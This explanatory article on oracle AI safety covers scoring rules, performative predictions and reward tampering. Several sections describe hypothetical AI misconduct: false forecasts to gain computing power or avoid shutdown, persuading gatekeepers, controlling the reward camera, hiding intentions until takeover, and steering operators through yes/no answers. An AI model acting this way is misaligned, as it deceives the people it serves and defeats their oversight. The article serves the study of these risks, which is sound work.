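# Oracle AI: whether a system that only answers questions avoids extreme interventions

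## What an oracle AI is and why it was thought safer

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that only answers questions. Researchers who study the risks of very capable AI have discussed the design since at least 2008, mostly as a safer alternative to systems that act in the world by themselves. Simple oracles are common. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists the calculator as a narrow oracle that already outperforms people. The debate is about general oracles, which would answer questions on medicine, war or engineering better than any human expert.

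Suppose a health ministry has two systems of that ability, and a disease kills about 40,000 people a year. The ministry tells the first system to make next year's death toll as small as possible, and asks the second what the death toll will be.

The first system is an agent, while the second only prints a figure. The agent selects its outputs for the outcomes it expects them to cause. It may order vaccines and hire nurses, but it may also find that sealing off the worst-hit province scores better than any vaccine, or that the reported death toll falls fastest if hospitals falsify the cause of death on certificates.

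Sealing the province is an example of an extreme intervention, meaning an action or plan far outside what people would normally do or approve, which a system picks because it scores highest on the objective. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) explained that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables, and the objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. The ministry's objective depends only on recorded deaths, so the agent will give up any amount of freedom of movement or honesty in the records to reduce that number by one.

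How extreme the intervention is depends on the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a search or training process selects for high scores on its objective. A weak search through ten plans that officials have drafted will find the vaccination drive, but if the search is strong and covers everything a government could do, it will find the death certificates.

Russell's claim has a gap that matters for oracles. As *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, observes, it is likely to hold where a system maximises or minimises some quantity until it reaches unusual values, and less obviously so where the quantity only has to take a plausible value. Accuracy looks like the second kind of target. (The post's title suggests how much comfort its author took from that.)

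### The argument in premises

Written out, the case for the oracle is short:

1. Extreme interventions come from goals about the state of the world.
2. An oracle's goal, if it has one, concerns the truth of its claims.
3. So an oracle gains nothing by intervening, however capable it is.

People often make a stronger claim for oracles. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, an early essay hostile to the idea, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the usual opening remark as "It wouldn't need any goals at all. It would just answer questions." He replies that correct answers to hard questions are a tiny fraction of possible outputs. Something has to decide what to find out and which lines of reasoning to follow, and a process that reliably finds such rare outputs exerts strong optimisation pressure, whether or not anyone says it has a goal.

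This refutes the version of the argument that says an oracle has no goals. It is a weaker objection to the numbered argument, which accepts that the oracle has a goal and claims only that accuracy is a harmless one. An objector has to show that optimising for true answers leads the oracle to favour some states of the world over others, which doesn't follow from optimisation alone.

Another reason for preferring oracles is that their designers need to specify less. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagines libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups each building an autonomous AI that they regard as safe. Each group would have to give its system most of its own values, so the systems would differ, but all the groups would agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper uses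 approximate Kolmogorov complexity (roughly, the length of the shortest complete description of a thing) as a rough measure of difficulty, and on that basis rates a safe autonomous AI as many orders of magnitude harder to achieve than a safe oracle.

This shows that the specification is shorter, provided someone can write it down. The same paper describes the difficulty of defining "stays in its box". A rule has to let the machine's waste heat reach the outside world but forbid the machine to build a laser and blast its way out. The rule must also still work if the system discovers a better physics in which our terms no longer refer to anything. The paper acknowledges that designing a utility function that would make an oracle safe is not much simpler than doing so for AI in general.

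### What it means to have accuracy as a goal

In practice, Premise 2 means that somebody scores the oracle's forecasts and training favours whatever scores well. Not every scoring rule rewards honesty, so training has to use one that does.

Suppose the ministry asks for the probability that the toll will exceed 40,000, and the oracle's real estimate is 70%. One obvious penalty is the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the toll exceeds 40,000 and 0 if it doesn't. If the oracle reports 70%, its penalty is 0.3 if the toll exceeds 40,000 and 0.7 if it doesn't, for an expected penalty of 0.42. If it reports 100%, the penalties are 0 and 1, for an expected penalty of 0.30. The oracle can therefore lower its expected penalty by exaggerating.

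Squaring the distance removes the problem. This is the quadratic rule:

| Report | Penalty if the toll exceeds 40,000 | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty, at a true belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The bolder forecast does better when the event happens and so much worse when it doesn't that it loses on average. So does every other report. For a true belief $q$ and a report $r$, the expected penalty is

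$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

and the right-hand side is smallest when $r = q$. A rule under which honest probabilities earn the best expected score is called a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if every other report scores worse.

The quadratic rule also treats the two outcomes alike, so swapping "above 40,000" for "40,000 or below" changes nothing in the marking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of goals on this kind of symmetry. It defines a system as goal-directed if, all else being equal, the system prefers one outcome in its environment to another. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, has no such preference if its training objective is log likelihood (another strictly proper rule), but it acquires one if its designers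 give one category double weight. In the ministry's case, if errors counted twice whenever the toll exceeded 40,000, the same belief of 70% would produce a best report of about 82%.

This guarantee holds only if the forecast does not influence the event. Otherwise, the forecaster can change $q(1-q)$, the penalty that even an honest forecaster must expect. Most work on scoring rules assumes there is no such influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states the assumption explicitly. Its fourth condition is that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the predicted event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that without this assumption, the report with the best expected score generally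 differs from what the forecaster believes.

### Three properties that come apart

The statement that an oracle AI "only answers questions" tends to combine three different claims: that the system takes no actions except answering, that it has no goals about the world, and that it has no concern for the future. Any one of these can be true of a system when the other two are false.

An AI investment adviser could communicate only in text and still be trained to maximise the money its clients keep with the firm over ten years. Although it would only answer questions, its training would favour answers for their effect on what clients do over that decade. *Superintelligence 15* records Bostrom's version of this point, which is that an oracle may be either a tool that is not agent-like or a rational agent that can act only through its answers.

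An automated observatory could point its own telescopes and choose each night's targets to make its forecasts of asteroid orbits as accurate as possible over the next ten years. It would move heavy equipment and plan far ahead. But its goal would not favor any asteroid position over another, and would concern only the truth of its claims in the sense of premise 2.

The remaining case is a warehouse robot whose reward depends on whether the parcel in its grip reaches the right shelf. It acts physically and has a goal about the state of the world, but that goal doesn't extend beyond the current episode, the stretch of interaction over which its reward is added up. Each episode lasts for one parcel. A system or training objective is myopic if it counts only the result of the present answer or episode.

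An oracle has the first property by definition. The safety argument needs the second, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Neither property guarantees the third, though several proposed designs for safer oracles rely on it.

The first property offers less protection than it appears to. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and claim that the dangers of losing control require all three. Restricting a system to answers reduces its affordances but does not eliminate them, because the answers reach people. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* cites role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out. He succeeded in three of five attempts. Five games between people are weak evidence about machines, but he had only text and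 ordinary human intelligence to work with.

If the ministry's oracle had only the first property, it might secretly share the agent's goal. It could then falsely forecast 90,000 deaths to frighten the ministry into buying vaccines, which would effectively make the forecast an action.

### From Bostrom's term to Scientist AI

Bostrom apparently suggested the name first, according to the EA Forum's entry *Oracle AI*. By 2008 the idea was common enough for Yudkowsky to complain that people kept reinventing it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published the first long treatment, *Thinking inside the box*, in the journal *Minds and Machines* in June 2012. They examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. In his 2014 book, Bostrom compared the oracle with the genie, which carries out its owner's wishes;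 the sovereign, which acts on its own goals; and the tool, which is supposed not to be an agent. Most of this early work assumed a finished superintelligence and focused on how to contain it. According to *Oracle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, some people treat the study of oracles as simply the study of boxed oracles.

According to Bengio and colleagues, a language model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed, though developers usually make it so afterwards by training it to follow instructions and earn human approval. Something close to an oracle therefore already existed as an intermediate product. In 2025 they proposed Scientist AI, a system that estimates how probable statements are and has no goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) contrast this with older work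 on containment, because they want to train the system that would be in the box so that it is unlikely ever to develop preferences. In the current version of the argument, given in *AI Safety* (2026), training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions after deployment, which removes the incentive to manipulate people or acquire influence.

The recent argument reaches the same conclusion as the 2008 proponents did, but it is based on what an oracle's training selects for rather than on the oracle's purpose. It is the better argument because it is about a procedure that engineers can inspect, though it can also fail in more ways.

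In the ministry's case, the sealed province could come back in four ways. First, the goal of accuracy might itself be the cause, if an oracle that can influence events scores better when the world is easier to forecast. Second, the forecast might change the toll, as when the ministry reads "60,000", buys vaccines, and 30,000 people die. Heitzig (2026) writes in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that an answer somebody acts on is one of the causes of the events it describes. Where several forecasts would each come true once announced, something has to pick between them. Third, training might leave unintended goals in the system, for instance by teaching it to imitate people, who have goals of their own. Fourth, the oracle might work as intended, and the ministry might ask it which measure would reduce deaths the most and then carry out the answer.

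## Why a goal of accuracy can reward control over the world

Under a proper scoring rule, an oracle gets its best expected score on a single forecast by reporting what it believes. But the health ministry would more likely run its oracle for years and add up its scores. If the ministry asks 1,000 questions a year for ten years and gives one point for each right answer, an oracle that gets 60% right can expect 6,000 points.

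Early on, the oracle could give a false answer that has a 10% chance of persuading the ministry to buy a much larger computer, on which it would get 80% of questions right. The false answer loses the oracle at most one point, but gives it a 10% chance of an extra 0.2 points on each of almost 10,000 later questions, an expected gain of about 200 points. An oracle that picks its answers to maximise the ten-year total will give the false answer.

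More generally, let $c$ be the points that a manipulative answer loses on the present question, $p$ the probability that it wins some advantage, $g$ the gain from that advantage on each later question, and $n$ the number of later questions. Manipulation pays when

$$p\,g\,n > c.$$

Here $c$ cannot exceed one point, while $n$, the number of questions remaining, grows with how long the oracle is expected to be in use. Even if $p$ is one in 1,000, the expected gain from an advantage that raises the score from 60% to 100% exceeds one point once more than 2,500 questions remain.

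A larger computer is one such advantage. Easier questions are another, because an oracle that gets the ministry to ask how many months next year will have can score 100% without getting better at anything. Avoiding shutdown also helps. If the ministry plans to retire the oracle after three years, the oracle stands to lose 7,000 questions and about 4,200 points. Controlling the marking would help most, since whoever fills in the marks can award all 10,000 points whatever the answers were. These aims are instrumental, meaning that they are useful for the score, so the oracle doesn't need to value computers or survival for their own sake.

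### All answers ever, or this answer

The wording of the goal makes a large difference. "Maximise the number of true answers ever given" is about the worst choice, because the oracle can then raise the number of questions it answers, $n$, as well as its accuracy. It would score highest by asking itself trivial arithmetic questions as fast as the hardware allows, and people with difficult questions would be an obstacle because those take longer to answer.

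The goal "Give the most accurate answer to this question" sets $n$ to zero, which removes the reason to seek easier questions or a longer life, but not the reason to seek computing power. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The AI has a single question and no later rewards, yet it turns the solar system into computing hardware to find the answer.

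Bostrom's tenth chapter therefore describes a stricter setup. The operators load one question into memory before the program starts. The oracle works from a stored snapshot of the internet, uses no more than a fixed number of computational steps, and stops when it has delivered its answer. The operators reset the machine before asking another question. The step limit removes the incentive to acquire more hardware, and stopping after one answer removes the incentive to influence later questions. Neither measure protects the scoring of a forecast about next year, because the scoring happens after the oracle has answered and may depend on what people did with the answer.

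The 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box* considered a wider set of precautions. Armstrong and colleagues wanted physical confinement in every case, but judged it insufficient because the oracle is only useful if its answers leave the box. Rules about how operators may deal with the oracle have a similar weakness, since a persuasive oracle could influence the people who apply them. Another option, utility indifference, which Armstrong had proposed in 2010, changes the goal itself. Engineers adjust it so that the system values two outcomes equally, such as being switched off and being left running, and gains nothing by working for either. Armstrong and colleagues did not think this fully solved the problem. They were even more wary of training by reward, because it gives the oracle a reason to take over the source of the reward.

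### The box and the camera

Ten years later, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) developed that last worry into an argument with explicit assumptions. The argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions, receives observations and a numerical reward, and learns which actions bring more reward.

Their example sets aside the difficulty of saying what we want by imagining a magic box that correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Cohen explains in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that two models of the world then fit everything the agent has seen. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model, it equals the number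 the camera reads.

The same ambiguity arises for an oracle trained on marks. If the clerks made no mistakes, "reward comes from being right" and "reward comes from a 1 in the ministry's table" both fit every past mark.

Cohen restates the six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plainer words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
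2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and plans rationally in the light of them.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model.
4. A test that would separate the two models costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably bring it about.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest that can be won.

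The first and third assumptions imply that the agent considers both models plausible. The second and fourth imply that it tests them, for instance by getting a sheet of paper with a different number placed between the box and the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the distal model and from then on plans to control what the camera sees. The fifth assumption makes it likely that some plan would secure that control permanently, and the sixth makes it likely that people who tried to stop the plan would fail.

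An agent might need to take over the world to keep a piece of paper in front of a camera. Cohen argues that tampering without power is a poor long-term plan because people would notice the paper and switch the agent off. Bengio and colleagues infer that the mere prospect of tampering later gives the agent a reason to preserve itself and hide its intentions until it has a workable plan for taking over.

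The agent also never reaches a point where it has enough. Cohen notes that if it can raise its chance of full reward from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, it will do so, because its objective doesn't count the energy spent as a loss. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation by two of the paper's authors, lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the threats to the camera. The agent can always use more energy to guard against these threats, and people need that energy to live.

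Locking the marking software would not be enough. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, with a reward function that always gives the maximum reward. Cohen doubts this danger applies to an agent that plans with a model of the world and already has its reward function, since such an agent needn't model the function as something it could change. He thinks the function's inputs, which for the ministry are the death certificates, are open to tampering either way.

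### Which assumptions an oracle could fail

The third assumption can fail in a small enough world. For a program that has only played chess, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates chess and stores the result in a memory cell. An oracle confined to abstract mathematics might be in a similar position. A general oracle wouldn't be, because it has to understand hospitals, computers and ministries to answer the questions, and including a marks table in that understanding adds almost no complexity.

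The fourth assumption is more promising. If the agent counts only the next few rewards, an experiment takes up much of the time it cares about. If it has stopped learning, it can't use the result. Cohen thinks the second, third and fourth assumptions are the most likely to fail, but doubts that many developers would give up long-term planning or continual learning without a good reason.

Someone building an oracle has such a reason and gives up less, because answering a question about next year's deaths does not require planning to collect rewards over the next decade. An oracle that had stopped learning would become out of date, but operators could still give it new hospital records with each question.

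An oracle has a narrow range of actions, but text that reaches the outside world may be enough to satisfy the fifth assumption. Cohen tried to break this assumption with a design called Boxed Myopic AI, which shuts the human operator in with the machine for the whole episode. The first and sixth assumptions mostly describe abilities that an oracle better than any human expert would probably have.

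### Taking away one condition at a time

Three requirements underlie the six assumptions and the inequality. The oracle must choose answers based on their expected consequences, it must value later rewards, and at least one available answer must lead to control over the world.

Without the first, even a large $pgn$ doesn't affect the oracle's answer, because no part of the program calculates it. The oracle estimates 70% and prints 70%, without comparing what the ministry would do on reading 70% with what it would do on reading 90%. Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* discusses systems of this general kind. One that imitates a person tries to produce an output indistinguishable from that person's, and forecasts consequences only where this helps it predict what the person would do. That exception matters if the person is a schemer. Some effects of such an oracle's answers will still be bad, but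 the oracle hasn't searched for answers that have those effects.

Without the second requirement, $n$ is zero and any loss of points is enough to deter manipulation. But even partial concern for the future can make manipulation worthwhile. If each later question counts for 90% as much as the one before it, all later questions together are worth nine present ones. An advantage of 0.4 points per question is then worth 3.6 points, so a lie that loses a full point now is worth telling as long as its chance of working is above about 28%.

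Small distortions, however, add much less to the expected penalty. Under the quadratic rule, moving a forecast one percentage point away from the oracle's honest estimate adds only 0.0001. An oracle with the same weak concern for the future would do that for a chance of about one in 36,000. Whether training can produce a system with no such concern is a separate problem.

Without the third requirement, a far-sighted and calculating oracle answers honestly only because no other strategy would serve its goal better. Its safety then depends on circumstances that could change. A new reader, or a more capable version of the oracle, could raise $p$ above zero.

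Engineers could try to keep $p$ low by letting the oracle make only true statements. Cohen objects that they would have to train a filter on examples that people have labelled true or false. The filter might learn to pass what is true, what people would judge to be true, or whatever leads someone to press the key for "true". Either of the last two rules would barely hinder a manipulative oracle, which has little use for claims that people disbelieve. Engineers could require a statement to pass under every plausible reading of the labels, but then the oracle could say only what is obvious and familiar.

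Armstrong and Cohen independently considered another scheme, which rewards a statement for improving the listener's own predictions. Accuracy is still the target, but an oracle could score very well by tricking the listener into running a program that takes over the world and enters the correct prediction for her.

### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

A critic can fairly complain that the ministry's oracle behaved like an agent because the example made it one. It was designed to pick answers that maximise a ten-year total, and the rest of its behaviour followed from that. Why would anyone build an oracle that way, or get one by accident?

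The hosts of Hear This Idea raised a related objection with Cohen, drawn from Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward determines which systems training keeps, but those systems don't necessarily pursue reward. Similarly, a breeder may choose the best performer from each litter of dogs, but the dogs need not know the breeder exists, let alone try to please him.

Cohen replies with the example of a system that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it must use the early attempts to learn what raises the score and the later ones to raise it. Any system that is good at this treats the score as evidence about what it should be doing. He adds that a system that has found this strategy effective in one setting would at least consider it in others.

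The reply is a good one for tasks of that kind, but it is much less clear that answering questions is such a task. The ministry could train its oracle on thirty years of hospital records with known outcomes, then use it without ever showing it another score. The oracle would then have no score to investigate while in use. Cohen is willing to describe supervised learning, which trains a system on labelled examples, as very myopic reinforcement learning, where only the next prediction counts. In the essay he mentions the claim that advanced supervised learners would make deliberate errors at critical moments to take over, but he puts off discussing it. His argument therefore largely doesn't apply to such a predictor, and the case against it has to rest on goals that training might create unintentionally.

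Another reply builds on Yudkowsky's point that something has to decide what an oracle finds out. If that part of the oracle chooses whatever it expects to improve accuracy most, the oracle already has a limited form of agency. If the oracle is also allowed to send requests to outside machines, renting all the servers differs only in degree from renting one more.

This gives a system a reason to gather resources before answering, as in the Riemann case, but not to survive afterwards or to cultivate a ministry that asks easy questions. It would have a reason to do those last two things only if something linked one answer to the rewards for later ones, as in the case of the investment adviser trained on ten years of its clients' money.

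### Steering by yes and no

The ministry might limit the oracle to one-word replies. One argument against even this design is that "yes" and "no" can spell out any finite plan, since any such plan can be written as a string of zeros and ones. An oracle that had earned people's trust through a long run of correct answers could then eventually get them to carry out whatever plan served it best.

The point about strings is correct but proves little, because somebody has to ask for each bit. A page of 3,000 characters at eight bits each takes 24,000 questions of the form "Is the next bit a 1?", and the people asking would know that they were writing out a text one bit at a time. The one-bit limit does not stop an operator who wants a dangerous plan, but that is a different problem.

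A stronger version does not need the dictation. The ministry already bases decisions on the oracle's answers to questions such as whether closing the schools would save more than 1,000 lives, whether the rival forecasting system is less accurate, and whether a larger computer would improve the forecasts. Twenty yes/no answers have about a million possible combinations, and one of them may leave the oracle with the larger computer and no rival.

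The oracle still has less freedom than you might infer from that number. The ministry picks the questions, so the oracle mostly cannot influence outcomes that no question concerns. A false answer that somebody can check loses the oracle a point and some trust, which lowers $p$ for every later attempt. The safest lies would be about what would have happened under the option the ministry rejected. If the ministry keeps the schools open on the oracle's advice, nobody will observe how many people would have lived if the schools had closed.

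A yes/no limit therefore reduces how much each answer can achieve but does not change the incentive. Steering also requires consistency, since twenty answers that push for different outcomes achieve nothing. The oracle must either remember its plan or, if the operators reset it each time, work out what its other copies will say. The ministry could make this harder by writing all its questions in advance and not acting on any answer until it has them all. No answer could then influence a later question, though the full set could still influence what the ministry did next. The ministry would also have to give up follow-up questions, which tend to be numerous in an epidemic.

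## Predictions that change what they predict

An oracle that answers one question and then stops has no later scores to improve, but its answer can still affect the event the ministry uses to score it. Suppose the ministry asks for the probability that next year's toll will exceed 40,000, and buys more vaccine when the answer is higher. The oracle then has no single probability to report, because the probability changes with the answer it gives.

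A forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts is called a performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for the problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their opening example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Forecasts of traffic and crime can make the predicted event less likely, since drivers avoid the predicted jam and police patrols may deter the predicted burglaries.

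According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Simon, as well as Grunberg and Modigliani, used theorems from topology to prove that a forecast can influence events and still be accurate.

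### A forecast that starts a bank run

Let $f(p)$ be the probability of an event once the forecaster has announced the probability $p$. If nobody acts on the forecast, $f$ is the same for every $p$. If the announcement encourages the event, $f$ rises with $p$, and if it prompts people to prevent the event, $f$ falls. It can be hard to guess whether $f$ will rise or fall. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how a high price in a public prediction market on one side winning an election can make that win more likely, or can make it less likely by persuading the side's supporters that they don't need to vote.

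A report $p$ is a fixed point if $f(p) = p$, meaning it is still correct after people have heard it. It is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score when its own effect on the outcome is included. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty. After announcing $p$, a forecaster believes the probability is $f(p)$, so the report matches that belief only if the two are equal.

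In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. They assume that

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these is a fixed point. If the AI announces 10%, most readers leave their money in the bank, and the probability of a bank run is 10%. If it announces 90%, enough of them withdraw their money to make the probability 90%.

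The table shows how a forecaster that cared only about its score would judge this. It gives the expected penalty under the quadratic rule and the score under the paper's version of that rule, in which higher is better. With two outcomes, the score is one minus twice the penalty. The figures were calculated for this report from the paper's function.

| Report | Probability of a run after the report | Expected penalty | Score |
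|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 | 0.84 |
| 10% (fixed point) | 10% | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| 60% (fixed point) | 60% | 0.240 | 0.52 |
| 90% (fixed point) | 90% | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | 0.89 |

The forecaster's best report is 100%. This overstates the danger by about five percentage points and very probably ruins a bank that an honest forecast of 10% would very probably have left standing. The forecaster favors this report over the honest one even though it answers only one question, expects no further reward and has no goal besides accuracy.

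The forecaster's preference for disaster, however, depends on the particular numbers in this example. If the middle fixed point were at 40% instead of 60%, the best report would be 0%, and the probability of a run would be 5.4%. A forecaster of this kind ranks outcomes by how well it can forecast them, regardless of whether they are good or bad for anyone.

### Why accuracy favours predictable events

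The expected penalty under the quadratic rule, $(r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, adds the error in the report to the unpredictability of the event. The forecaster can reduce only the first term if the forecast doesn't influence the event. If it does, $q$ becomes $f(r)$ and the forecaster can reduce both terms.

The second term, unpredictability, is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero for a certainty. In the bank's case, the false report of 100% adds only 0.003 in error and lowers the unpredictability from 0.09 to 0.051.

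Choosing a different proper scoring rule doesn't help much. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a bank has a 10% or a 90% chance of a run. A forecaster that hasn't seen the coin honestly reports 50%. One that has seen it could also report 50% every time and get the same average score, but under any strictly proper rule it gets a higher average by reporting the true chance, 10% or 90%. So the expected scores for honest reports of 10% and 90% average out higher than the expected score for an honest report of 50%, and at least one of them must be higher than it.

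Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point that lies between other fixed points never has the best score. With two outcomes, the forecaster therefore always prefers the highest or lowest fixed point, so it would never prefer the 60% forecast.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the worst case: "a dead human is more predictable than a live one." That is true, but it describes only the direction of the incentive. A system that can only publish forecasts can cause such an outcome only by influencing its readers, and how much it can influence them depends on $f$.

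### How far the best report is from an honest one

Bank runs are unusually sensitive to forecasts, so a case with a weaker response is a fairer test. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 70% when the forecaster announces 50%, and rises by a fifth of a point for each further percentage point announced, the only fixed point is 75%, with an expected penalty of 0.1875. If the forecaster announces 83.3% instead, the true chance rises to 76.7% and the expected penalty falls to 0.1833. Exaggerating can therefore improve the forecaster's score even when there is only one honest answer and the world responds weakly to the forecast.

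The reason is that the error term grows with the square of the misreport, so a small misreport adds very little to it, while the change in the event's unpredictability is roughly proportional to the misreport. Lowering the bank forecast from 10% to 9% adds at most 0.0001 to the error term but cuts the overall penalty by about 0.003. Reporting honestly minimizes the penalty only where the two effects happen to balance, for instance at a fixed point of exactly 50%, or where $f$ is flat.

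Oesterheld and colleagues prove this formally. If the scoring rule is smooth and strictly proper, and $f$ is drawn at random from a smooth distribution over possible functions, there is zero probability that some report strictly between 0% and 100% is both optimal and a fixed point. They also show that for any strictly proper rule and any fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a world in which that is the only fixed point and the forecaster still scores better by reporting something else.

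A forecaster that is almost never exactly honest could still be nearly honest in almost every case, so the size of the error matters more than its existence. The paper shows that, for a yes/no question under the quadratic rule, the error in the best report is at most the steepness of $f$ times the report's distance from 50%. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most a hundredth of a point, the forecaster will exaggerate by at most half a point. If it moves the probability by half a point, the error can reach 25 points. In the paper's simulations of yes/no questions, some cases reached the limit whenever the steepness was 0.5 or less.

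This is reassuring about forecasts that few people act on, and the opposite about a ministry that bases its budget on the oracle.

A better scoring rule can shrink the error, but it makes the rewards for accuracy very uneven. For yes/no questions, the paper proves that if the steepness of $f$ has a known limit, there is a proper rule under which every optimal report is as close to honest as you like. The rule used in the proof is exponential. With a steepness limit of 1 and an allowed error of 0.01 (in the paper's measure of distance), accuracy at a probability of two thirds would count for about 130,000 times as much as accuracy at one half. Someone paying a human forecaster this way would offer a fortune for some questions and a few cents for others, and a model trained on this rule might never learn to forecast near 50%. The paper shows that every rule with this guarantee has the same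 defect. The forecaster would also still prefer some fixed points to others, since a nearly honest 90% and a nearly honest 10% earn different scores.

Even that solution fails when a question has three or more possible outcomes, as most questions a ministry cares about do. Whatever rule the designer picks, some possible $f$ within the steepness limit will make every nearly honest report score worse than a clearly dishonest one. This happens because the forecaster can shift its forecast between equally predictable distributions while losing little score, and the shift can push the world towards a more predictable distribution.

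The paper's simulations used 1,000 random worlds to estimate how large the errors might be in ordinary cases. Each world had five outcomes, and the true distribution was a linear function of the forecast. The optimal report was found in 948 worlds, and the other 52 were abandoned because the computation took longer than two minutes. The average distance between the optimal report and the resulting true distribution was 0.100, which is about the error a forecaster makes by moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The average distance to the fixed point was larger, at 0.152, because a dishonest report also moves the true distribution in the same direction.

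Half of the errors were below 0.076, so a minority of bad cases raises the average. More importantly, nobody knows what distribution of $f$ real forecasts face. The simulated worlds were drawn at random, and the paper calls the setting a toy. In most of those worlds the forecast had considerable influence, probably more than a typical published forecast has. The simulation shows that large errors don't require a contrived example like the bank, but it provides little evidence of how often they would occur in a health ministry.

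### When honest forecasts do harm

Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, has argued that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad, so an oracle that reports only fixed points may still be unsafe.

He imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and is willing to go up to £2 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the donation, and then gives £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor always gives £1 more, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. Neither result depends on the size of the original cheque or the amount subtracted or added, so a donor who subtracts a penny also leaves the charity with nothing.

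The example is sound, but it depends on the donation rising by a full pound for each extra pound predicted, as well as on the donor's quirk. Suppose instead that the donor starts from £1 million, raises or lowers the donation by 90p for every pound the prediction is above or below that, and then subtracts £1. The accurate prediction is then £999,990. At 99p in the pound, it is £999,900. In general, the accurate prediction shifts by the size of the £1 quirk divided by the difference between one and the donor's responsiveness. Self-confirming predictions become arbitrarily bad only as the world's response to the forecast approaches one for one.

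The same limit applies to cases with several fixed points. Between any two of them, $f$ has to rise by as much as $p$ does, so people must on average respond one for one over that range. Bank runs can meet this condition because depositors care mainly about what other depositors will do, but the death toll from a disease usually wouldn't. Armstrong largely concedes this. He thinks self-fulfilling forecasts are mostly found where events are already finely balanced, as in politics, and that the outcome with the forecast is usually not far from the outcome without it.

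Armstrong makes an exception for forecasts that suggest something nobody had thought of doing. Suppose the owner of a company that earns $100,000 a year asks an AI for next year's profit. If the AI answers "zero", the owner concludes that some disaster is coming and closes the business, which makes the answer correct. If it answers "ten million", the owner looks for the one wild gamble among the company's projects that could earn that much, puts all the money into it, and cancels the rest. In Armstrong's strangest version, the AI gives a profit figure whose digits, converted to letters, spell the beginning of "superintelligence". The owner takes the hint and builds a superintelligence, which then produces exactly the predicted profit.

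Something similar could happen to the ministry. Suppose officials expect about 40,000 deaths, and the oracle forecasts 11,300. They look for a policy that could produce that number and find that only sealing off the worst-hit province would do it. They seal it off, and 11,300 people die. The forecast was accurate and the oracle never recommended anything, but its forecast led the ministry to carry out an extreme intervention.

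Armstrong says that whether an oracle would ever give such an answer depends on how self-confirming these exotic forecasts are compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the oracle could find them. A program that has only extended stock-market series is unlikely to find one by chance. He worries more that an oracle will learn from the small effects of its everyday forecasts and gradually become good at influencing its readers. That can happen only if the oracle's training rewards those small effects.

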